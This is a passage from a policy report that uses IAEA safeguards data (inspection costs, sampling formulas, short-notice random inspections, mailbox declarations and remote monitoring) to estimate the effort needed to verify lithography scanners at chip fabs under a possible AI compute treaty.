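The main equipment inspectors use at an enrichment plant is portable. Durst and colleagues describe load cells to weigh cylinders, gamma-ray detectors to measure enrichment, and ultrasonic gauges to measure the thickness of cylinder walls, which affects the gamma reading. Inspectors keep this equipment in a locked room of about 4 by 4 metres at the plant.

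Inspectors spend a surprising amount of time on seals. They fix metal seals to the valve cover and drain plug of each cylinder, and they replace hundreds during a single annual check. To reduce this work, the IAEA has proposed sealing cylinders in groups with electronic seals that it can read remotely.

Permanent instruments were much rarer when Durst and colleagues wrote. The IAEA had made only limited use of a continuous monitor that detects highly enriched uranium in the product pipes. The monitor contains a radioactive source that needs replacing every two or three years. Operators and governments generally did not allow cameras in the cascade halls, so inspectors used temporary ones. These mostly watched cylinders move in and out of the feed and withdrawal stations during the annual check.

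Prices are much harder to find than descriptions. The IAEA's guide discusses the cost of fitting equipment to existing plants but gives no figures. It says that stable power and secure data lines throughout a plant would eliminate the most expensive part of the job. Existing fabs already have both, but a chipmaker might not let an outside agency send data over its network, and installing separate cables in a working cleanroom could be expensive.

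The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Across the roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations it covers, that averages about one camera and 18 seals each. The money to maintain them comes from a verification budget that averages about €132,000 per location and also pays for staff, travel and laboratories. Average spending on equipment must therefore be well below that figure, unless donors pay for much of it separately. An enrichment plant would cost more than the average location, but there is no good basis for estimating how much more.

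The evidence therefore lacks equipment costs for a scanner regime. A compute agency would need quotes for cameras, seals and data links that suit a cleanroom. It could not simply copy an IAEA price list, partly because it would have no use for load cells or gamma detectors.

### The cost of a field day

The IAEA's nuclear verification budget averages about €12,200 per field day, based on the budget for 2026 and the latest figure for field days, from 2023. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of an operating budget of €436.1 million. Nuclear Engineering International reported a total of more than 14,000 field days for 2023.

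The same budget can also be divided by the number of visits or of places visited:

| Verification budget of €171.4 million divided by | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 14,000 field days | €12,200 per field day |
| 3,000 field activities | €57,000 per activity |
| 1,300 facilities and other locations | €132,000 per location |

The years do not match exactly, but this probably makes little difference. The number of activities has barely changed. It was more than 3,000 in 2023, more than 3,000 in 2024 according to the IAEA, and nearly 3,000 in 2025 according to Xinhua. The 2026 budget is the same in cash terms as the 2025 budget, because member states rejected an increase to cover rising prices. If inspectors now spend 13,000 days a year in the field, the average cost per day is €13,200. If they spend 15,000 days, it is €11,400.

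Other omissions make the figure too low. The IAEA budgets another €94.6 million for policy, management and administration, which serve the whole agency. Adding verification's proportional share of that would raise the average to about €15,600 per field day. The figure also excludes voluntary contributions, which the IAEA uses for work that its regular budget doesn't cover.

Even so, €12,200 is much more than one extra day in the field would cost. The verification budget also pays for laboratory analysis, camera maintenance, satellite images, and staff in Vienna who compare each country's reports with what inspectors found. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, and their cost would be the same if an inspector stayed at a plant for an extra day.

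If an inspector costs €200,000 a year to employ and spends 80 days in the field, with travel and lodging at €500 a day, each field day costs €3,000, about a quarter of the average. This is a rough estimate because all three inputs are assumptions. An extra day on a trip already under way would cost even less, provided the inspector had no other work waiting.

Applying either cost to an enrichment plant requires converting PDI into field days. The table below shows this conversion for the 1985 plan, assuming one travel day each way and two inspectors on each interim visit.

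| Part of the year | PDI | Travel days | Field days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual check, 10 inspectors | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 10 interim visits, 2 inspectors each | 54 | 40 | 94 |
| 12 cascade-hall visits, 1 inspector each | 12 | 0–24 | 12–36 |
| **Total** | **116** | **60–84** | **176–200** |

The lower figure assumes that inspectors combine every cascade-hall visit with another inspection, and the higher figure assumes that they make a separate trip each time. On these assumptions, a PDI takes about 1.5 to 1.7 field days. Inspecting the plant would cost €2.2 million to €2.4 million a year at the average rate, or €530,000 to €600,000 at the assumed €3,000 a day.

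A new compute agency should use the average for its total budget, since it would need a headquarters, data systems and analysts before its first inspection. The lower rate is better for narrower decisions, such as whether to visit an existing site six or twelve times a year. Using the average there would make extra visits look about four times as expensive as they are.

Spreading the same 54 interim PDI over 15 visits, as in the text of the 1985 booklet, would add 20 days of travel but no time at the plant. A compute agency with inspectors based in Taiwan or South Korea could avoid much of that travel.

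### What carries over to a fab

Most of the 116 PDI in the 1985 plan are needed because uranium is a bulk material that inspectors have to weigh and assay. Boyer says that inspectors can weigh a cylinder to within about 1 to 5 kg, while portable detectors measure enrichment with an uncertainty of 5% to 25%. Laboratory analysis of samples has an uncertainty of only 0.1% to 0.5%. Small errors add up over many cylinders, so the books at an enrichment plant never balance exactly. Durst and colleagues explain that the IAEA may ask for further checks if the discrepancy approaches 75 kg of uranium-235.

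The annual check at a fab should need far fewer than 50 PDI if its purpose is only to confirm that the scanners are present, even allowing for cleanroom procedures and for opening panels to check that a machine is complete. An EUV site has about 19 EUV scanners on average, according to the estimate above, while an enrichment plant may store hundreds or thousands of cylinders. Inspectors would also identify scanners by serial number, which involves no measurement error.

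The 54 PDI of interim inspections are harder to judge. Most of them would be unnecessary under a treaty that limited only the number and location of scanners. But if the treaty also limited what the scanners print, inspectors would have to follow wafers and masks through the fab, much as they follow cylinders through an enrichment plant. In a report on plants that convert uranium and make fuel, the Pacific Northwest Laboratory warned that verifying the full flow could take a very large inspection effort. A large fab has many more wafers in progress than a fuel plant has cylinders, and each wafer passes through the scanners many times.

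The 12 PDI of cascade-hall visits carry over best to chip fabs. Inspectors could compare the fab floor with a declared layout and look for lithography scanners that had appeared, disappeared or changed. At enrichment plants, the IAEA keeps reference photographs on site between visits, in a container that it and the national authorities both seal, and fab inspectors could do the same. They could also use a laser scanner to make a three-dimensional record of the room, as the IAEA has done to verify the design of newer enrichment plants. Chipmakers might object to the level of detail, as centrifuge operators do.

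Design verification would probably take a larger share of the work at fabs than at enrichment plants. Fabs regularly add and upgrade scanners, and the EUV fleet could more than double by 2031. If new fabs needed the monthly or quarterly visits that an enrichment plant can get during construction, rapid building would require more inspectors well before the new scanners began production.

Rules on when inspectors may visit would need attention as well as the number of inspection days. Some countries do not allow unannounced visits to cascade halls at night, at weekends or on holidays, according to Durst and colleagues. Fabs run around the clock, so a similar rule would prevent surprise visits for most of the week. This would matter little for confirming that a 150-tonne EUV machine was still in place, since nobody could remove and return one over a weekend, but much more for checking which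 masks were in use.

Chipmakers might prefer to keep inspectors out of the lithography area and let them monitor everything that enters and leaves. Negotiators considered a similar arrangement for enrichment plants, in which inspectors would treat the cascade hall as a closed box and control its perimeter. The IAEA booklet describes the seals and surveillance this would require as complex, costly and intrusive. The approach might suit a fab better if inspectors only need to know whether a scanner has left the building, because scanners are large and rarely move. A system that had to account for every wafer would face the same problem that made the approach unattractive for enrichment plants, because wafers cross the perimeter constantly.

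## Sampling theory: how many tools and sites must be visited

Enrichment-plant records show roughly how long a visit takes, but a compute agency would also have to decide how many scanners and fabs to visit. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation among 2,000 scanners, inspectors would need to check about 277 scanners if 20 were in violation, but 1,900 if only one was. These figures are too low if all the violations are in one fab, because inspectors who never go there will find none. Visits on unpredictable dates help, but they are much better at exposing a missing scanner than one that prints forbidden chips for a few weeks.

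### Sample size for individual scanners

Suppose that d scanners in a fleet of N break the rules, and inspectors check n scanners chosen at random. The chance that one particular violating scanner escapes the sample is 1 − n/N. If it does, the chance that another also escapes is 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all d of them. Multiplying these chances together gives b, the probability that inspectors miss every violation. The denominators differ only slightly, so replacing each with their average, N − (d − 1)/2, barely changes the answer and gives a simple formula:

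n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − b^(1/d))

For 2,000 scanners, 20 violations and a 5% chance of missing them all, the steps are:

- 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861
- 1 − 0.861 = 0.139
- 2,000 − 19/2 = 1,990.5
- 1,990.5 × 0.139 = 277 scanners

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives the same formula but omits the small correction to N, raising the answer to 279. The IAEA often plans for less certainty than 95%, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%, and the choice greatly affects the amount of work.

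| Chance of finding at least one violation | 1 violating scanner | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 586 | 259 | 68 | 14 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 1,368 | 738 | 217 | 45 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 1,553 | 901 | 277 | 58 |

The IAEA chooses d by dividing the amount of material it wants to be able to detect by the amount in a typical item. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) models a fuel plant with 20 large cylinders of uranium and about 2,000 finished fuel rods in stock. A cheat could get a significant quantity from two cylinders, but would need 863 rods. For a 95% chance of detection, the IAEA formula therefore requires inspectors to check 16 of the 20 cylinders but only seven of the rods.

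Scanners are like the cylinders, since a few of them can do a lot of damage, while AI chips are more like the rods. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* roughly estimates the cost of inspecting the chips.

The growth of the fleet matters for the same reason. If the fleet grows from 2,000 to 4,000 scanners but the number of violations stays at 20, the sample doubles to about 556. If violations instead made up a fixed 1% of the fleet, the sample would grow only slightly, from 277 for 2,000 scanners to 288 for 4,000 and 292 for the estimated world fleet of 8,550, and it would never exceed 299.

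A fixed number is the better assumption for scanners, because a secret AI programme's need for chips doesn't grow when fabs elsewhere buy more machines. If five EUV scanners were enough for such a programme, inspectors would have to check 169 of the 375 expected at the end of 2026, and 405 of the 900 projected for 2031.

### From scanners to sites

Inspectors have to travel to a fab to sample its scanners. Suppose there are 300 fabs, which is close to the number of 300 mm lines that hold equipment, and one of them is cheating. If inspectors visit 60 fabs chosen at random each year, they have a 20% chance of visiting the cheating fab that year. The chance that they miss it three years in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so they have a 49% chance of visiting it at least once. Raising that three-year chance to 95% would take 190 visits a year, and reaching 95% in a single year would take 285.

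The same 60 visits go much further under a narrower treaty. The table uses the site estimates from the industry counts above.

| Scope | Sites | Chance of visiting one cheating site in a year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 20 | 100%, with three visits to each site | 100% |
| EUV and immersion | 100 | 60% | 94% |
| All 300 mm lines | 300 | 20% | 49% |
| All scanners | 850 | 7% | 20% |

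An agency that counts scanners instead of sites can badly misjudge the effort involved. Suppose 2,000 scanners, roughly the estimate for EUV and immersion tools combined, are spread evenly over 100 fabs. A random sample of 277 would include scanners in about 95 of the fabs, so it would save very little travel. An agency short of money might prefer to visit 14 fabs and check all 20 scanners at each, for a total of 280 checks, slightly more than the formula requires.

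This plan would have a 97% chance of finding at least one violating scanner if 20 different fabs each had one, but only a 14% chance if all 20 were in the same fab. In the formula, each violating scanner counts as a separate chance of detection. When all 20 are in one fab, inspectors either reach all of them or miss all of them, so there is only one chance.

A cheating government would probably concentrate its violations at one site, because fewer people would know about them and because a wafer has to return to a scanner for many layers, which is easiest within one fab. An agency should therefore plan for a single cheating site and use the tool-level formula to guide what inspectors do once they arrive.

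At a fab with 20 scanners, five of them in violation, checking nine at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one violation. If the chance of visiting that fab is 20%, the overall chance of detection is about 19%. Checking all 20 scanners raises it only to 20%. Inspectors would therefore gain more from using extra days to visit more fabs than from making each visit more thorough. But reading a few more serial numbers takes so little time that they might as well check every scanner at the fabs they visit.

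### Visits on unpredictable dates

A short-notice random inspection takes place on a randomly chosen date, with less warning than a safeguards agreement normally requires. An unannounced inspection gives no warning. The IAEA already made unannounced visits to the cascade halls at enrichment plants, and it developed short-notice random inspections for plants that make reactor fuel, where material arrives and leaves between annual checks.

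The number of visits needed depends on how long the evidence lasts. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, consider an enrichment plant whose operator has understated its capacity by 20% and uses the hidden part to enrich undeclared uranium. The operator needs 19 days to make a significant quantity, and undeclared cylinders stay connected to the plant throughout. The operator can cheat at any time in the year except during the 14-day annual check, which leaves 351 days. With r random visits, the chance of catching the cheat is:

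1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Thirteen visits give slightly more than a 50% chance, the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium. By the same formula, a 90% chance would take 42 visits.

For a fab that inspectors could visit on any day of the year, the formula gives very different results for a missing scanner and a misused one. The table assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation if they arrive during it.

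| Days on which the violation is visible | Random visits a year for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 36 | 155 |
| 30 | 9 | 35 |
| 60 | 4 | 17 |
| 180 | 2 | 5 |
| All year | 1 | 1 |

A scanner moved to a secret fab is missing every day, so one visit is enough to discover that it is gone. Inspectors would have to visit each fab capable of a forbidden production run 35 times a year to find, with 95% confidence, a run that occupies the scanners for a month.

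### Mailbox declarations

Another weakness of random visits is that inspectors see only what is at the plant that day. Mailbox declarations help cover the other days. The operator files data every day, in a form that nobody can alter later, without knowing whether inspectors will come to check it. If the entries for randomly inspected days prove correct, inspectors can reasonably trust the rest.

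*Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) sets out three conditions for that inference. Every item must be available for selection at some point, the operator must declare it before knowing whether inspectors will choose it, and the operator must not alter it between selection and checking.

They tested the method at a Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina. The mailbox was a desktop computer locked inside a sealed metal box, with an opening for the floppy disks on which staff submitted their data. From March to August 1993, IAEA inspectors made eight unannounced visits of two or three days each. According to a later account, *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, most came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office.

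The declarations worked well, with staff filing about 80% of the entries on fuel assemblies within a day of the event and most of the rest after a weekend. Keeping the assemblies available was harder. Each one was supposed to stay in storage for seven days, later reduced to four, so that inspectors had a chance to check it. Because of production needs, about 20% stayed for four days or fewer. An assembly that leaves early may never be available for checking, which violates the first condition.

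Fabs might find this condition easier to meet. Scanners stay in place for years, and a wafer spends weeks or months in production anyway, so the operator wouldn't have to delay anything for inspectors. A fab's mailbox could record which masks each scanner used and how many wafers it exposed. Inspectors would compare the latest entries with the masks and wafers on the floor, though they could check only a small share of what a large fab processes.

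### Effects on inspection effort

Random inspections don't necessarily take fewer days than scheduled ones. Boyer and colleagues calculated that, at a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, six random visits a year would require the operator to hold each cylinder for 32 days, and each inspection would take five days. With 14 visits, the holding time would fall to 14 days and each inspection would take three days, so inspectors would spend 42 days a year at the plant instead of 30.

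They favoured the 14 visits plus the annual check, for a total of 15 trips a year, compared with the 17 to 21 that inspectors were making at the time. They expected the total effort to be about the same or slightly higher, but inspectors would now be able to detect undeclared production. These are estimates for a proposed system.

Few measured results exist. The best come from Tokai in Japan, a large site that reprocesses spent fuel and makes plutonium fuel. Nagatani, Asano and colleagues describe the old system at the fuel plant in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*. Under that system, 11 scheduled visits took 154 PDI a year, and the annual check took another 25. The operator also stopped production for 22 days a year to make the scheduled visits easier.

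The random visits were planned to avoid those stoppages. Inspectors would give notice at 8:30 a.m., receive a list of the plant's nuclear material within about 20 minutes, and start checking by 9:00, when material normally begins to move.

In 2008 the IAEA began a three-year trial of random inspections across the site, with 30 to 36 a year and access within about two hours. Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues report in *The site approach* that the Japanese government's own inspectors, who accompany the IAEA's, needed about 30% fewer PDI than before. They suggest that the IAEA may have saved a similar share, but give no figures.

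This result only weakly supports expecting savings at fabs. The trial also relied on automatic instruments to measure material as it moved around the site, and there is no way to tell how much of the 30% came from them. Two Japanese inspectors had to stand by in case the IAEA called an inspection, and waiting time doesn't count as PDI. A compute agency that promised surprise visits would also need staff on standby.

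The IAEA has nevertheless kept using the method. Japan introduced it at a plant that makes low-enriched fuel (Osabe and Okamura, *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*). The IAEA's current approach to Canada includes short-notice and unannounced inspections, according to *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors* (2024).

### A cheat who chooses the moment

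The calculations so far assume that violations happen at random times, but a cheat would plan around the inspectors. Twelve visits on fixed monthly dates would never catch a production run that fitted between two of them. The same number of visits at random times would have a 64% chance of catching a 30-day run.

Game theorists study this problem through inspection games, in which an inspector and an operator each choose their timing with the other in mind. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a version in which the outcome depends on how quickly inspectors detect the violation.

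In a simple example, an inspector makes one visit during the year and a full check at the end. If the visit is always in the middle of the year, a cheat can go undetected for six months by starting either at the beginning of the year or just after the visit. The inspector can shorten this by choosing a random date in the first 63% of the year, with later dates more likely than earlier ones. A cheat who has to fix the starting date in advance can then go undetected for at best 1/e of a year (4.4 months) on average, which is over six weeks shorter than with the fixed visit.

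But operators can see inspectors arrive, so one who waits until after the year's only visit to start cheating would have an average of 7.6 months before the final check. That is worse for the inspector than the fixed date. Random dates lose their value once the operator knows no more visits are coming, so an agency would have to keep some chance of returning, even to a fab it had inspected the week before.

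If the agency visited all 300 fabs in a strict five-year rotation, its chance of visiting the cheating fab within three years would rise from 49% to 60%, provided that the cheat did not react. But after each visit, the fab's operator would know it was safe until the next rotation began. Drawing the fab for each visit at random from the full list removes that safe period and lowers the chance of reaching a given fab in a year only from 20% to 18%.

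*Unannounced interim inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) compares an inspector who fixes the dates of two visits at the start of the period with one who decides during the period when to visit. In equilibrium, the inspector's strategy and both sides' payoffs are the same in both cases. An agency could therefore plan a year's travel in advance without losing anything, as long as it kept the dates secret.

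*Recursive inspection games* covers a cheat who needs several successful violations, such as thefts that together supply enough material for a bomb. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This result is useful for inspecting scanners because a government might need several forbidden production runs to make enough chips, and inspectors wouldn't know how many it had completed.

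Surprise visits have exposed violations. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors visited Iran's Fordow enrichment plant unannounced and found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). A scheduled visit might also have found them, but Iran would have had time to reverse or hide the changes.

### Where the formulas break down

These sample sizes assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they check a scanner that has one. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to check about 554 scanners instead of 277 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 violations. If they recognise it one time in ten, even checking all 2,000 scanners gives only an 88% chance. Repeating the checks would help if inspectors missed the violation by chance, but not if the operator had hidden it from that kind of check.

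Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with material that is only partly missing. The IAEA distinguishes between gross defects, where most or all of an item's declared material is missing, partial defects, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. Reardon and colleagues concluded that inspectors at a fuel plant could find gross defects if they had the resources for enough tests. But once the uranium was inside the fuel rods, sampling would probably miss partial and bias defects unless inspectors also used a measure such as surveillance.

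A missing scanner is a gross defect, which almost any inspector could recognise. An unauthorised upgrade is more like a partial defect. A scanner that prints forbidden chips may have no defect, so inspectors might not recognise the violation even if they arrived on the right day. The 35 visits a year needed to catch a month-long run are therefore a minimum.

Inspectors would also have to resolve false alarms. If 1% of checks wrongly suggested a violation, a sample of 277 would produce about three. Checking serial numbers should produce very few, but checking production logs would probably produce more, because fabs have many innocent reasons to change masks or run a layer again.

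Sampling also depends on a complete list of scanners, because a machine that its owner never declared, such as one in storage, can't be in a sample of any size. To find such machines, an agency would have to trace them through sales, shipping and service records, and have the right to visit sites not on the list.

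## Data on whether remote monitoring saves inspection days

A planner can reasonably assume that remote monitoring and lighter rules for trusted countries will together cut routine inspection at fabs by 5% to 20%, with no reduction in the first few years. The evidence is thin and seems contradictory. A statistical analysis of IAEA records links remote monitoring to slightly more inspection, but the IAEA estimates that it saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, roughly 3% of a recent year's total. Even a 20% cut would save barely enough money to pay for the equipment and the people who review its data.

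### Remote monitoring and two legal changes

Cameras and detectors at nuclear plants used to store their data until an inspector came to collect it. In 1998 the IAEA began operating some systems that send the data to its offices. By 2022 it was receiving more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states.

Two legal changes that came into effect over the same period also affect the number of inspection days. An Additional Protocol is an agreement that a government can add to its main safeguards agreement, based on a model that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Under it, the government reports on more of its activities, such as uranium mining, nuclear research and exports, and inspectors may visit more places. This gives the IAEA more work, at least at first.

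Under Integrated Safeguards, the IAEA can inspect a country's declared plants less intensively. At power reactors, for example, it can extend the timeliness goal for spent fuel from three months to a year. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a country qualifies once it has both agreements in force and the IAEA has found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity anywhere in it. Integrated Safeguards covered 67 states in 2019. The IAEA reviews its finding every year, so a country can lose this status. For 2019, the IAEA could not repeat the finding for one state.

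### A regression on 43 years of data

A 2024 regression study tried to separate these effects. Its formula predicts the IAEA's total PDI for each year as a constant plus eight variables, each multiplied by its own coefficient. A coefficient of −10 would mean that PDI falls by 10 when that variable rises by one and the other seven stay the same. The data came from the IAEA's annual reports and safeguards statements for 1980 to 2022.

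The study fitted three versions of the formula. The full version used all eight variables. The best-fit version left out the total number of facilities, which improved the balance between accuracy and simplicity. The shortest version came from repeatedly dropping the weakest variable until all the rest were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Variable | Full version | Best-fit version | Shortest version |
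|---|---|---|---|
| States under Integrated Safeguards | −176.4 | −177.7 | Large decrease |
| Additional Protocols in force | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Increase | Increase | Dropped |
| Remote data streams | About +2.5 | About +2.5 | Dropped |
| Voluntary funding from member states | Not significant | Not significant | Dropped |
| Amount of nuclear material | Not significant | Not significant | Dropped |
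| Total facilities | Not significant | Left out | Left out |
| Year | Not significant | Not significant | Increase |

Each additional state under Integrated Safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days of inspection (PDI) a year, and each new Additional Protocol with an increase of similar size. Each extra remote monitoring data stream was associated with about 2.5 more PDI, the opposite of the effect expected in the study.

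The study then repeated the analysis with the number of inspections in place of PDI, and the results were much weaker. With all eight variables included, neither Integrated Safeguards nor remote monitoring had a significant effect. With only four variables (Integrated Safeguards, remote monitoring, voluntary funding and the year), each state under Integrated Safeguards was associated with about 10 fewer inspections, but this formula explained little of the variation from year to year.

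### Is a saving of 176 PDI per state plausible?

The figure is not plausible as a literal saving for each state. Across the 67 states covered in 2019, it would come to about 11,800 PDI a year, which is probably more than the IAEA's current total. Nuclear Engineering International reported more than 14,000 field days for 2023. At 1.5 to 1.7 field days per PDI, the ratio estimated above for an enrichment plant, that is about 8,200 to 9,300 PDI.

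The Additional Protocol result makes the saving of 11,800 PDI hard to believe. A saving larger than the remaining total is possible, since the IAEA might otherwise have needed more than twice as many inspection days. But in 2019, 131 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. If each protocol added 176 PDI, together they added about 23,100. Subtracting the 11,800 saved leaves a net increase of 11,300 PDI. This is more than the IAEA's whole inspection effort, which would mean that inspectors would have worked less than zero days without the protocols and remote monitoring.

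Costs by country also indicate that any real savings must have come mainly from the few countries with large nuclear industries. In 2019 the IAEA spent €20.3 million on safeguards in Japan, €11.9 million in Canada and €6.3 million in Germany, all of which were under Integrated Safeguards. But at least eight of the 67 states, among them Iceland, New Zealand and the Holy See, cost only about €35,000 each, which pays for about three field days at the IAEA's average cost. These figures already include any savings, but countries with so little to inspect can never have needed 176 PDI a year.

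The study's two results are also hard to reconcile. If 10 fewer inspections save 176 PDI, each inspection takes about 18 PDI. But the average is only about four PDI per inspection, based on the estimated yearly total and the 2,262 inspections that the IAEA made in one recent year.

The most likely explanation is that the data can't separate the variables' effects. There are only 43 yearly observations for eight variables, and most of the variables rose together. No state was under Integrated Safeguards before 2001, so about half the observations contain no information about how its spread affected inspection. Every state under Integrated Safeguards also has an Additional Protocol, so the two variables tend to move together, which often produces one large positive coefficient and one large negative one. Consecutive years also tend to resemble each other, which can make results look more certain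 than they are.

The remote monitoring result has the same weaknesses and some of its own. The IAEA's reports sometimes counted facilities with remote monitoring, sometimes states and sometimes individual systems. If each of the 1,790 streams really added 2.5 PDI, remote monitoring would account for about 4,500 PDI a year, around half the total. More plausibly, the IAEA installs remote monitoring where its workload is already growing. Before-and-after data from individual facilities could test this, but the study had only worldwide totals.

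The finding that Integrated Safeguards reduces inspection is still believable, because the rules explicitly allow less of it, but the size of the reported reduction is of no use for planning.

### Where the saved days go

The IAEA's estimate of 277 PDI saved in 2010 compares the work inspectors did with the work they would have done without remote monitoring, which is different from what the regression measures. If inspectors spent the saved days on other inspections, total PDI would not fall.

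Sending data remotely apparently frees inspectors' time for other activities, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which sets out the projects for which the agency wants outside support. It counts 148 facilities in the remote network, growing by about 5% a year. If the network had grown at that rate since 2010, it would have had about 85 facilities that year, and the 277 PDI would come to about three per facility.

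Published estimates of the saving from Integrated Safeguards are also modest. One from 2004 was about 5% of all PDI, and about 20% for reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. Five per cent of the current total would be roughly 450 PDI a year, a small fraction of what the regression implies. A later estimate for light-water reactors, the most common type, was a saving of several hundred inspection days.

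The IAEA has more recently revised how it plans inspections for each country, and by mid-2025 it had applied the new method to 45 states. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), almost all of them could expect the same number of field activities or fewer, a few needed slightly more, and the overall number barely changed. An inspectorate with a fixed budget and a growing list of tasks will probably give any inspectors it frees up other work.

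During the pandemic, remote systems kept sending data while travel was restricted, which helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material between visits. Inspectors still had to visit in person, however, and in 2021 quarantine added 2,136 days to their time in the field, more than 14% of all field days that year.

Remote monitoring also creates office work, which PDI doesn't measure. The data arriving at headquarters doubled in three years, to about a terabyte a month in 2021. The IAEA says the harder problem is producing software that can handle so much data in so many formats, since inspectors often have to reach a decision within 48 hours. Information technology has overtaken equipment as the largest item in the safeguards department's budget after staff.

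Software is starting to reduce the review work. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised image-recognition software to review camera footage at seven Canadian facilities. The agency reports that this saves inspectors substantial time but gives no figure. At some sites, operators can use another system to find out within 2 to 48 hours whether to proceed or wait. If they can proceed, staff can, for example, weld a container of spent fuel shut without waiting for an inspector.

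### Instruments that decide when inspectors visit

Remote monitoring could save more inspection days if inspectors came when the instruments found a problem and made fewer scheduled visits. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) explore this in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, using a reference plant with eight identical units and a total capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year. They calculate that an operator who re-piped one unit and fed it from the other seven could make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 12 bombs a month. The re-piping might take only days, so a monthly visit could easily come too late.

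The design includes 24 enrichment monitors, one on each feed, product and tails pipe of every unit. Scales would continuously weigh the cylinders connected to the plant, and automatic stations would measure cylinders as they arrived and before they left. Together, these instruments could show whether the uranium entering each unit matched what came out. The operator could also ship product without waiting for an inspector, which would give it a reason to accept the equipment.

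A dishonest operator could get around all of this by reporting that a unit was shut for maintenance. Inspectors would then have to visit after every shutdown or risk missing the re-piping. Goldston and colleagues therefore suggest adding instruments such as lasers that detect gas escaping from an opened pipe, and cameras whose software reports a change in the pipework without releasing the image. The scales are also vulnerable because the operator would share control of them.

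Both problems would arise at a fab, where scanners regularly stop for maintenance and the operator keeps the logs.

To protect the plant's secrets, each instrument would send only a two-bit message, perhaps every six hours, showing whether it was working and whether an inspector needed to come. False alarms would have to be extremely rare, because the 24 enrichment monitors would send about 35,000 messages a year. If one in 1,000 were a false alarm, inspectors would make 35 unnecessary visits, more than the 23 visits in the IAEA's 1985 plan for an enrichment plant. With one monitor on each of the world's roughly 2,100 EUV and immersion scanners, even a rate of one false alarm in 35,000 messages would cause about 88 unnecessary visits a year.

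Goldston and colleagues do not estimate how many inspection days their design would save, but the 1985 plan suggests an upper limit. If instruments replaced all 54 PDI of interim inspections, and inspectors kept the annual check and the visits to the cascade halls, the total would fall by 47%, from 116 PDI to 62. No operating plant has yet shown a saving close to that. The enrichment monitors were just entering use in 2016, and the IAEA received an automatic cylinder station only in the year to June 2025.

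The best field result remains the reduction of about 30% at Tokai in Japan, though the trial there also introduced random inspections.

### What to assume for fabs

The 5% to 20% range comes from published estimates for Integrated Safeguards. The high end suits visits that only confirm scanners are in place, because cameras and seals can do much of that work, as they do at reactors. The low end suits visits that check what scanners print, because no proven instrument can distinguish a permitted exposure from a forbidden one. Savings from remote monitoring should not be added to this range, because the lighter inspection rules already depend partly on remote monitoring.

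A compute agency should assume it will save no inspection days in its first few years. It would still be installing and testing equipment, and it could not yet know whether a country had undeclared scanners. The IAEA typically needs several years of more intensive work before it can move a country to Integrated Safeguards.

The table shows what the savings would be worth at a fab that would otherwise need 40 PDI a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. It uses 1.6 field days per PDI and an assumed cost of €3,000 per extra field day. In 2019 the IAEA spent €4.1 million in voluntary contributions on 1,196 field days of extra monitoring in Iran and the related office work, or about €3,400 per field day, which gives the assumed cost some support.

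| Reduction | PDI saved | Field days saved | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 3 | €10,000 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 | €19,000 |
| 20% | 8 | 13 | €38,000 |
| 30%, as at Tokai | 12 | 19 | €58,000 |

The agency would have to subtract the cost of equipment and data review from any savings. In mid-2025 the IAEA had about 55,600 items of equipment and information technology, which had cost more than €259 million. That averages about €200,000 for each of the 1,300 places it inspects, or €20,000 a year if the items last ten years. If an analyst costing €700 a day spent half a day a week on each fab's data, review would add about €18,000 a year. The total of €38,000 a year equals the value of a 20% reduction in inspection days, so the agency would lose money if monitoring reduced them by less than that.

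The equipment figure could be too high or too low. It includes laboratory instruments and office computers that have little to do with remote monitoring, but many of the 1,300 places have almost no equipment, so a heavily monitored site costs more than the average. Replacing equipment is also a continuing expense, and the IAEA expects that from the late 2020s its needs will exceed past contributions.

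Remote monitoring may still be worth buying for what it reveals between visits. No existing instrument can reliably detect a month-long forbidden production run, but one that did could replace most of the 35 random visits a year that each fab would otherwise need. That would be a far larger saving than any in the table.

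## The Rokkasho reprocessing plant as a case of a very large site

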